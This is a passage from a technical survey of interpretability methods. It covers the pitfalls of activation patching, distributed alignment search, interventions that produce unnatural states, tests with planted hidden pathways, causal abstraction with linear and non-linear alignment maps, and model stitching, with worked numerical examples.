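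Suppose a model gives the right answer only if components A and B both work. Restoring A in the altered run doesn't bring the answer back, because B is still broken, but breaking A in the clean run makes the answer wrong. If either component is enough on its own, restoring A brings the answer back, and breaking A does nothing because B still works. For example, a model might have both a copied hint and its own calculation, either of which is enough to produce 408. An evaluator who only broke one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

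A successful restoration also doesn't show that the patched component produced the answer alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later unit combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the later unit brings back the answer, because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. Breaking components one at a time shows that the answer depends on the head, the unit and both words.

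### Recalled, inferred and guessed facts

A language model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored that fact, because the name sounds Swedish, or because it is guessing. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) compares activation patching results for each type of completion in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models.

They first had to sort the completions without looking inside the models:

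- **Guesses** were predictions of the right type, such as a country, that didn't hold up when the researchers reworded the question.
- **Heuristic answers** came from questions about invented people, whose details no model could have memorized. The prediction had to be among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and the researchers had to identify a superficial cue for it, such as the apparent nationality of the name.
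- **Recalled facts** were correct and equally stable answers about subjects that get many Wikipedia page views, with no such cue.

The researchers then added random noise to the model's representation of the subject, such as "Astrid Lindgren", which lowered the probability of the predicted word. They restored the original activations in one place at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned. For recalled facts, the largest effect came from restoring the MLPs in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are the blocks of ordinary units that alternate with attention heads in a transformer. For guesses, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristic answers, no position was decisive.

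Another test blocked the end of the prompt from receiving information about the subject through attention. In GPT-2 XL, this cut the probability of the prediction by about 80% for recalled facts and 40% for guesses, but had little effect on heuristic answers.

Averaging hid these differences. When Saynova and colleagues mixed 330 recalled facts with 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses, the average again peaked in the middle layers. A researcher who saw only that average would conclude that the model was recalling facts, although two-thirds of the completions were heuristic answers or guesses. Earlier studies had treated correct answers as recalled facts. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 correct completions used in one of these studies and found 510 that probably relied on heuristics and 365 that the model was unlikely to have memorized.

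They also trained a small classifier to identify the type of a completion from its patching results. It chose among four types, the fourth being ordinary text that states no fact, and was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. This suggests that patching can help identify the route behind an individual answer. However, the heuristic group contained invented people and the recall group well-known subjects, so the classifier may partly have detected whether a name was familiar. They also acknowledge that their filters missed some doubtful cases, and that the results varied with the probability the model assigned to its prediction.

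### Components that cover for each other

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced GPT-2 small's solution to the indirect object identification (IOI) task to 26 attention heads in 7 groups, now one of the best-studied circuits in a language model. Some heads detect which name occurs twice, others pass on its position, and "name mover" heads use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

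When researchers disable a name mover, backup heads that normally contribute little partly compensate for it, so patching makes the name mover look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups replace about 70% of what the missing component contributed. A component that had added 1 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.3.

This happens in more than one circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer of a language model causes another layer to compensate. This occurs even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, an open research model, across a million pieces of text. When some heads were removed, other components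 made up for part of the loss. This was common for heads in the later layers of various models.

Backups are one example of a wider problem, which is that a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) analyze it in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Let Y be the logit difference, with the state of the rest of the network in first place and the state of the patched head in second:

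restoring effect = Y(altered, clean) − Y(altered, altered)

breaking effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, altered)

The interaction effect is the breaking effect minus the restoring effect. It is zero if the head contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the network does.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using altered prompts in which no name occurs twice. Restoring L9H9, a name mover, raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Breaking the same head in the clean run lowered it by only 0.294, the 12th-largest effect. The interaction effect was therefore −2.281. Heads that help detect the repeated name had almost no restoring effect but a noticeable breaking effect, because their signal is useful only when other heads can act on it. Ranking heads by either effect alone would therefore miss part of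 the circuit.

The disagreement depends strongly on the altered prompt. When a prompt changed only a noun from singular to plural, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the IOI task, the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three different names. With three different names, it fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. But small changes can hide relevant heads. After the names are swapped, each prompt still repeats a name, so patching misses some of the heads that detect repetition.

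Interactions between groups of heads can even reverse a group's effect. Disabling the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads pushed the model toward the correct name when the circuit was working and toward the wrong name when it was disabled.

Patching heads together can reveal such dependencies. Three heads that Wang and colleagues had classified as backups had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. For another backup head, the breaking effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were disabled, as expected of a real backup. But 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every group soon becomes impractical. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using interaction effects to decide which groups to examine. They also warn that the small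 artificial transformers researchers often use to check patching methods mostly lack these interactions. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction effect was essentially zero everywhere.

### Patching along a chosen direction

A layer carries many kinds of information at once, so researchers often replace only the part of its activations that lies along one direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction along which this replacement changes the answer as intended. However, the direction it finds can change the answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

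*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) starts with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x. The network multiplies these values by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results, so it returns x through the third unit. The first unit has no influence on the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but stays at 0 in normal use.

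Suppose a researcher patches along the direction that gives equal weight to the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The units hold (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second. The patch has to raise the sum of the first two units from 1 to 5, so it adds 2 to each. The units now hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher would expect the same output from patching the third unit, which carries the input, but that unit still holds 1. The output rose because the patch activated the second unit, which was dormant in both original runs.

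Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Their prompts differed only in whether "John and Mary" or "Mary and John" went to the store. The right answer was the same for both, but the repeated name was in a different position. Giving the model the wrong position should make it choose the wrong name. Patching a direction that DAS found in one layer's MLP reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%, yet replacing all of that MLP's activations increased the difference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the difference by 140.7% and flipped 74.8% of the answers, and this direction lost little of its effect in the same check.

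Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, dispute this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the MLP direction failed to find any relevant structure, because it flipped only 4.2% of the answers. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can leave the answer unchanged, especially if the model barely favored one name at the start. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three components with an effect of this size would reliably flip the answer.

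Wu and colleagues also argue that the check can reject good directions. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so an accurate direction may include some of that variation. They apply the check to the third unit of the small network, which does carry the input, and the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8. But it falls only because they leave the direction shorter after removing part of it. Restoring its length, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, brings the output back to 5. Restoring the length of the misleading direction also gives 5, so this network is too simple to show whether the check works.

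The two sides disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. Neither thinks the MLP normally supplies the position of the repeated name. Wu and colleagues regard a dormant pathway as a fact about the network that a good method should be able to discover. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what could change an answer, but an evaluator who wants to know what produced the answer needs to exclude dormant pathways.

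A trained direction can also have too large an effect even when no dormant pathway is involved. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of a direction with that of replacing the entire state at the same place. When a state is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. So if the whole changes the logit difference by 4 and one part changes it by 12, the remaining parts must change it by about −8. The part's larger effect doesn't mean it isolates the relevant information better than the whole does.

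Patching a DAS direction often has a larger effect than replacing the entire state. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged movie reviews, patching a DAS direction in the last state before the output changed the logit difference 3.0 times as much as replacing that whole state. In the published results of CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

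Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, even when the patch already has more effect than changing the whole input would. They replaced it with one that penalizes any departure from the effect of changing the whole input. For patches just before the output, this brought DAS close to the whole-state result across fourteen models. Whole-state patching needs no training, so an evaluator can always report it alongside the trained result.

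### States the network never produces

Patching mixes activations from two runs, and the mixture may be a state that the network never reaches by itself. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle. Suppose a network's natural states all lie within 1 unit of the center. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 units from the center and outside the circle. They found that three common types of intervention, including distributed alignment search (DAS), push real networks' states away from the natural ones.

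A patched state outside the natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. Grant and colleagues call the departure "pernicious" if the unusual state activates a hidden pathway, because the patch can then produce the expected answer in a way the network never would. They tried to reduce this risk by adding a training objective that keeps patched states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the objective reduced departures without making the intervention less accurate. But it reduces all kinds of departures and doesn't identify which ones are harmful.

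Testing a detector for harmful departures requires cases where the true mechanism is known. Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

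Each modified model contained 24 planted units. A planted unit responds to one direction in the activations, but only when the value along that direction exceeds the highest value that any test prompt produces. The units therefore stay inactive on every test prompt and don't change the model's choices. An intervention can push the activations past the threshold and switch the units on. In three versions of the experiment, the activity was visible in individual units, because either new units became active or existing ones left their usual range. In the fourth version, called in-range, the pathway spread its influence over 128 existing units and kept each within its usual range, so only their combination was unusual.

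Liu and Chen performed 1,405,500 interventions in 928 experimental configurations. The interventions included ordinary patches, shifts along the average difference between two groups of prompts, and several forms of DAS. For each intervention that produced the intended answer, they switched off the planted pathway. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

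The obvious way to detect such cases is to measure how far the patched state lies from natural states. Liu and Chen compared this with their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, which repeats the intervention but keeps every later MLP unit at the end of the prompt within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer. The score is the resulting drop in the logit difference in favor of the chosen answer, divided by the typical natural logit difference. For example, if the typical difference is 3 and the restriction lowers the patched run's difference from 4 to 1, the score is 1. A variant first replaces the later activations with the closest combination of similar natural activations.

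The table shows how well each method separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. The ranges are AUROCs across the models and both tasks.

| Method | Pathway visible in single units | In-range pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Effect of adding the unnatural part to ordinary runs (Grant and colleagues) | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
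| Variant that matches natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance was often worse than chance at separating genuine interventions from those that worked for the wrong reason. On the pronoun task, its AUROC was below 0.5 for every model and every version of the pathway, so the genuine interventions tended to produce less natural-looking states. Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

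Their test did much better on visible pathways, as expected, because it looks for that kind of activity. When the planted units were new, the test came close to switching them off, which is also how Liu and Chen had labeled the cases. The in-range pathways are a harder and more informative case. The 0.94 comes from GPT-2 on the verb task, and the AUROC on the three larger models was between 0.39 and 0.70. The variant reached 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but on the pronoun task it reached only 0.48 with Qwen and 0.57 with GPT-2.

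Training a direction with DAS made the problem worse. With visible pathways present, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the planted pathway. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen also prevented DAS from using the directions that mainly carry the genuine signal, so a method that relied on that signal should mostly have failed. On the pronoun task, DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways.

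In GPT-2, penalizing DAS for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of pronoun successes that relied on visible planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But in the restricted searches, the remaining successes still came almost entirely from planted pathways, even with the penalty.

Liu and Chen then looked for signs of hidden pathways in the four models without planting any. They counted a success as suspicious if the Hidden-Pathway Contribution was above 1. At most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions were suspicious for any combination of model and task, including IOI. In Pythia-6.9B, they prevented DAS from using the direction it would normally have found and the single direction with the most variation. It still succeeded 2,232 times, none of them suspicious. The genuine signal apparently extends beyond the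 directions they excluded.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of its 71 on the pronoun task were suspicious. All of these came from interventions at the end of the prompt and involved normally active units whose values were outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model, and because other components may respond to the restriction in ways that distort the score.

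The low rates for standard interventions are evidence against only some kinds of pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible, but at most 2.6% when it was in-range. The test also restricts only MLP units at the end of the prompt, so it could miss a hidden pathway through attention heads or earlier positions.

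## Can causal abstraction establish which algorithm a network runs?

Activation patching can show that part of a network affects the answer, but not what that part represents. Causal abstraction uses patching to test a specific hypothesis about this. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, proposes where the network stores each of the algorithm's intermediate values, and then changes the same value in both. If the network's answer always changes in the same way as the algorithm's, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

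### Separating two orders of addition

The programs (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) give the same sum for every input, so asking questions can't distinguish them, but an interchange intervention can. This is an activation patch that tests whether the replaced part carries a particular variable. The program runs on one input, the base, but takes one intermediate value from its run on a second input, the source.

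Take (1, 2, 3) as the base, for which both programs answer 6, and (4, 5, 7) as the source:

- In (a + b) + c, the intermediate value from the source is 4 + 5 = 9. Adding the base's 3 gives 12.
- In a + (b + c), the intermediate value from the source is 5 + 7 = 12. Adding the base's 1 gives 13.

If a researcher patches the place where a network should hold its intermediate sum, an answer of 12 is evidence for the first order and an answer of 13 is evidence for the second.

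The choice of numbers matters, because the order (a + c) + b also gives 13 here (11 + 2). With (4, 6, 8) as the source, the three orders give different results, 13, 15 and 14. If all the numbers are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, the first two orders agree only when a and c change by the same amount from base to source, which happens in 6.7% of base–source pairs.

An answer of 12 can also come from a layer that hasn't added anything yet and holds separate copies of the three numbers. Replacing the copies of a and b gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and replacing the copies of b and c gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13. The layer would pass the test for both orders without containing either intermediate sum. To detect this, the researcher can try to replace a alone. This should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the layer holds separate copies, but it won't work if the layer holds only a + b and c.

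### The formal definition

The formal version treats the algorithm as a causal graph, a set of variables connected by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable is a function of the variables that point to it. In the first program, a and b point to their sum, and that sum and c point to the output. To intervene, we fix one variable at a chosen value and compute the rest as usual. Let A(x, x′) be the algorithm's output on base x when a variable V is set to the value it has on source x′.

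The researcher also needs to say which part of the network stands for V. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment as a division of the network's variables into groups, with one group for each algorithm variable and an optional group for any leftover network variables. Each algorithm variable also gets a function that translates its group's activations into a value.

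A network may spread V over many units, so researchers often convert a layer's activations h into new coordinates first. They use an alignment map φ, which must be reversible. The intervention then has three steps:

1. Compute φ(h) for the base and φ(h′) for the source.
2. In φ(h), replace the coordinates that stand for V with those from φ(h′).
3. Use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network.

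If N(x, x′) is the network's answer after this, the condition is

N(x, x′) = A(x, x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′.

An algorithm with several intermediate variables must meet this condition for each variable and for combinations of them. The strictest definitions also cover activation values that no input produces, but experiments usually use only values from real runs.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested pairs for which the two answers match. Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers use IIA to describe partial agreement. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the same framework to describe many other methods, including activation patching and circuit analysis.

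### Distributed alignment search

A researcher who looks for V in individual units can miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The network's two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it outputs "true" if the units' sum exceeds 1.8.

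For the base (0, 1), the units are −0.34 and 0.94. For the source (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing the first input with the source's should give "true", because both inputs are then 1. But replacing the first unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false", as if the network did not store its first input separately. Rotating the activations back by 20° recovers the two inputs as coordinates, and replacing the first coordinate gives "true".

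DAS uses training to find such a rotation:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one or more of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions for each variable.
2. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm supplies the correct answer after the intervention.
3. The network runs on both inputs. A rotation converts the activations, the chosen coordinates move from source to base, and the reverse rotation converts them back.
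4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. The researcher measures the IIA of the finished rotation.

Geiger and colleagues tried causal abstraction on a hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the network must output whether (w = x) = (y = z), which is true when both pairs match or neither does. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are both true, while A, B, C, C is false. They trained small networks with three hidden layers to perfect accuracy, then compared three algorithms. The first computes both equalities before combining them, the second computes only the left equality as an intermediate value, and the third only stores a copy of the first object.

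The table shows the best IIA for each algorithm across several settings, measured on the pairs used to train the rotation. Guessing would give about 0.50. The last column comes from a search over groups of units without rotation.

| Intermediate values | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Groups of units, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
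| Copy of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first two algorithms are compatible, because a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one. Comparing them with the third algorithm is more informative, because the third solves the task just as well but scores near chance.

Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the directions for the left equality held the equality itself or just the objects from which a later layer could compute it. They trained a second rotation to find the first object within those directions, and its IIA was at most 0.51. The same check gave the opposite result for a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found directions with an IIA of 1.00 for a variable that records whether one word implies the other, but a second rotation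 recovered the identity of a single word from these directions with an IIA of up to 0.98. The layer was storing the two words, like the layer that holds copies of a and b, so even a perfect IIA did not show what the network had computed by that point.

### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria, using networks small enough to list the possibilities. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

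The first of their two strategies was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They tested every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the interpretations of its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations. This gave 45,543 interpretations, or about 536 per circuit.

In the second strategy, they started with an algorithm and searched for places in the network that matched it. They counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement and tested two of them. Both matched with an IIA of 100%, in 159 ways in total. Many of these matches differ only in where they locate the same formula, so an evaluator should worry less about the number of matches than about both formulas passing.

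XOR is an easy test to pass by accident because it has only four inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, and so only 16 base–source pairs. Adding three numbers from 1 to 10 gives a million pairs, so a wrong algorithm has many more chances to fail. But a larger network also has more places to search for a match. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

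Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This fits the contravariance principle that Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, which holds that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. In a network somewhat larger than the logic-gate ones, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody knows whether language models have fewer competing explanations, because nobody can list all the possible ones.

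Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. This view is close to Flanagan's tolerance of two descriptions of one machine, and neither is much help in building a monitor that reads intermediate values.

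### When the alignment map does the work

The rotation in DAS is a modest kind of alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test trivial. With no limit on the map, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

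- **Countable inputs.** It must be possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for texts and digital images.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random starting weights, if the computer doesn't round its numbers.
- **Reachable answers.** At every layer, some set of activations must lead to each possible answer.
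- **Enough room.** The network must have enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- **Correct answers.** The network must solve the task.

The sums show how the proof works. The base (1, 2, 3) can be coded as 123 and the source (4, 5, 7) as 457. A single real number can encode a whole input, so a flexible enough map can put the full code into every coordinate. In an ordinary run on the base, every coordinate is then 123, including the one for the intermediate sum. After the intervention, the coordinate for the sum is 457 and the rest are still 123.

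No ordinary run produces this mismatch, so the map's designer can choose which activations the map converts it back into. They choose activations that lead to the answer 12 to make the network match (a + b) + c, or 13 to make it match a + (b + c). The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are always enough for each mismatch to have its own. When base and source are the same, the map doesn't change the network's ordinary answer, so the fifth assumption covers that case.

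The map has become a table of answers, like the list of conversations in Block's thought experiment. The network only needs to be able to produce each answer from some internal state.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training can find one. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can on the IOI task, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm uses one variable to record whether the first or second name is repeated, then answers with the other name. To find the map, they trained a reversible neural network on a million interventions in the middle layer.

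The IIA reached 100% for models of every size whose weights were still random. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes correct answers. The algorithm could also be matched, though less accurately, to the two smallest models, which never learned the task even after full training. But when the researchers repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the largest model, they failed to find a good map for one run that had learned the task. They suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough.

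They also repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. With rotations, they saw the same decline in later layers as Geiger and colleagues, but with a non-linear map the decline disappeared. A random network reached an IIA above 80% for the algorithm that computes both equalities.

The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% IIA with every type of map. This may only reflect the limits of the maps, so it isn't enough to reject the algorithm. When the researchers trained a non-linear map on 1,000 examples, it reached more than 99% on those examples, so the information was present in the network. A low IIA can therefore mean that the search for a map failed even though the network has the variable.

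### Restricting the map to linear ones

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which assumes that networks store each variable along straight directions in activation space. This assumption often seems reasonable. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps on the IOI task rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy rose, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost 100% throughout. But some studies have found variables stored in other forms, such as days of the week arranged in a circle.

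Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Non-linear maps can make almost any algorithm pass, while linear maps can miss an algorithm whose variables the network stores non-linearly. One of their experiments shows what this means for choosing between two algorithms. Let p, q and r each be true if a certain pair of objects match. The network must compute

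(p and q) or (q and r),

which always has the same value as

q and (p or r).

The first formula has two ANDs as intermediate values, and the second has q and an OR. Non-linear maps gave both formulas an IIA of nearly 100%. Linear maps gave the second formula a higher IIA, and the first formula's IIA fell toward 50% in later layers, so restricting the maps to linear ones favors the second formula. But based on the scores during training, Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network might have learned the first formula in a linear form and later switched to a non-linear one. If they are right, the linear results favor the wrong algorithm.

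Causal abstraction with linear maps can also validate an algorithm that the network doesn't run. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) take a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and propose a false algorithm, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". The model's activations contain a direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two so that replacing a masculine subject's value with a feminine one pushes the model toward "are", even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb. Unlike the dormant pathways found with activation patching, both directions can be active in normal use.

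Their theorem gives conditions under which this must be possible. Suppose the two groups lie at least D from zero on opposite sides along the first direction, and values within a group differ by at most S. Along the second direction, the answer is plural above T and singular below −T. Ordinary inputs have values no larger than M in size and stay at least G from either threshold. The map multiplies a difference along the first direction by some factor k and adds the result along the second. A swap between groups must move any input past the far threshold, so k × 2D must exceed M + T. A swap within a group must not change the answer, so k × S must stay below G. A suitable k exists if

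G / S > (M + T) / 2D.

With D = 1, S = 0.2, T = 1, M = 3 and G = 0.5, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 2, so the false algorithm passes. Tight, well-separated groups make it easier for a false algorithm to pass. The condition does not require the network to connect the two directions. The researchers proved a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

Unlike the rule about gender, the second example is a plausible algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. It might do so by computing the ones, the tens, and a separate variable that records whether to carry a 1. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model works this way, replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

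Rotations failed to produce this effect reliably. A slightly more flexible map, which also applies a general linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates, succeeded. A researcher who looked only at the accuracy would conclude that Llama uses a carry variable at that layer. Three further checks suggest otherwise:

- **Geometry.** The researchers moved activations around the plane formed by the two coordinates. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. For a variable that a model does use, the number of a sentence's subject, the two directions lined up.
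- **Removal.** Deleting the plane reduced accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. Other components might have compensated for the loss, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.
- **Other amounts.** The same kind of map could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carrying procedure would do.

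### Penalizing complexity

A researcher could allow non-linear maps and accept the algorithm that needs the simplest map. This approach assumes that networks store the variables they use in an easily readable form, and that there is a fair way to measure simplicity.

In the Pythia experiments, only the most complex maps gave a high IIA on the IOI task at the start of training. As the model learned the task, maps with one or two layers became sufficient, and eventually a linear map came close. The complexity required can thus show that a trained model fits an algorithm more naturally than a random one does. But there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy. If one algorithm reaches 95% with a linear map and another reaches 100% with a two-layer map, the data alone don't determine which to prefer. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes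 and never settled it.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) takes the restriction to its extreme by not training a map at all. It keeps some of the network's activations, replaces the rest of the computation with simpler parts, and checks the smaller network with interchange interventions. Because the researcher fixes the map in advance, the map can't learn to supply the answers. However, the variables of the resulting algorithm are the activations that remain, so someone who wants to know whether the network adds a + b first still has to work out what those activations represent.

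### Testing on new inputs

The map in the triviality proof memorizes an answer for every combination of inputs. Testing on new inputs can catch a map that only memorizes, but whether it does depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. In the main IOI experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on new sentences, and random models still scored 100%. The training and test sentences shared many names.

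When the researchers tested the maps on entirely different names, the map for the random model failed. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and a linear map did fairly well. Testing on different names can therefore again show whether the model has learned anything that the algorithm describes.

High accuracy on new inputs doesn't necessarily decide between two algorithms for the same trained model. In the experiment with p, q and r, the non-linear maps scored nearly 100% on new inputs for both formulas. Harder splits between training and test data might separate them. For the sums, a researcher could train the map on numbers from 1 to 5 and test it on numbers from 6 to 10, or train it on interventions on one variable and test it on interventions on several at once. A map that supplies the answers itself should do worse on these tests than one that finds a sum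 the network computes, provided the network's own method also works across the split.

### Comparing with random networks

The last reply is to run the same search on a network with random weights, which measures how much of the IIA comes from the map. Geiger and colleagues did this for rotations. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, presumably because a larger layer contains more accidental structure that DAS can use.

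This comparison assumes that the map can exploit a random network about as much as a trained one. It can discredit a result, since an IIA of 100% on a trained Pythia model means little if the same map reaches 100% on a random one. A large gap is harder to interpret, because training also creates directions that the map can use to make a false algorithm fit. A random model presumably hasn't learned to control whether a verb is singular or plural, so the false rule about gender would probably fail on it and pass on the trained model.

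For the two orders of addition, comparing against a random network can at best check each result separately. If a trained network gives 12 with one linear map and 13 with another, and a random network gives neither, then training made both interventions possible. To find out which sum the trained network uses, the researcher would still have to remove each candidate direction and see whether the network becomes less accurate at ordinary addition.

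## How can two models be tested for the same method, and how many experiments does that take?

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that a researcher has already written down. An evaluator may only want to know whether two models work the same way, without having to describe how either one works. Several methods compare the models directly, and the simplest is model stitching.

### Joining two networks

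The researcher cuts both networks at the same layer and connects the first part of one, the sender, to the last part of the other, the receiver. They are joined by a small trainable layer called the stitch, which is usually little more than a linear map. The researcher then trains only the stitch to make the combined network answer correctly. If the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver was alone, researchers have often taken this as a sign that the two networks represent similar information.

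One reason for caution is that a stitched network can get every sum right even when its halves come from networks with different methods. For example, two networks might add 3, 4 and 5 in different orders, so that halfway through, one holds 7 and 5 and the other holds 3 and 9. If both finish by adding the two numbers they hold, the stitch can pass 7 and 5 along unchanged, and the second network's half returns 12.

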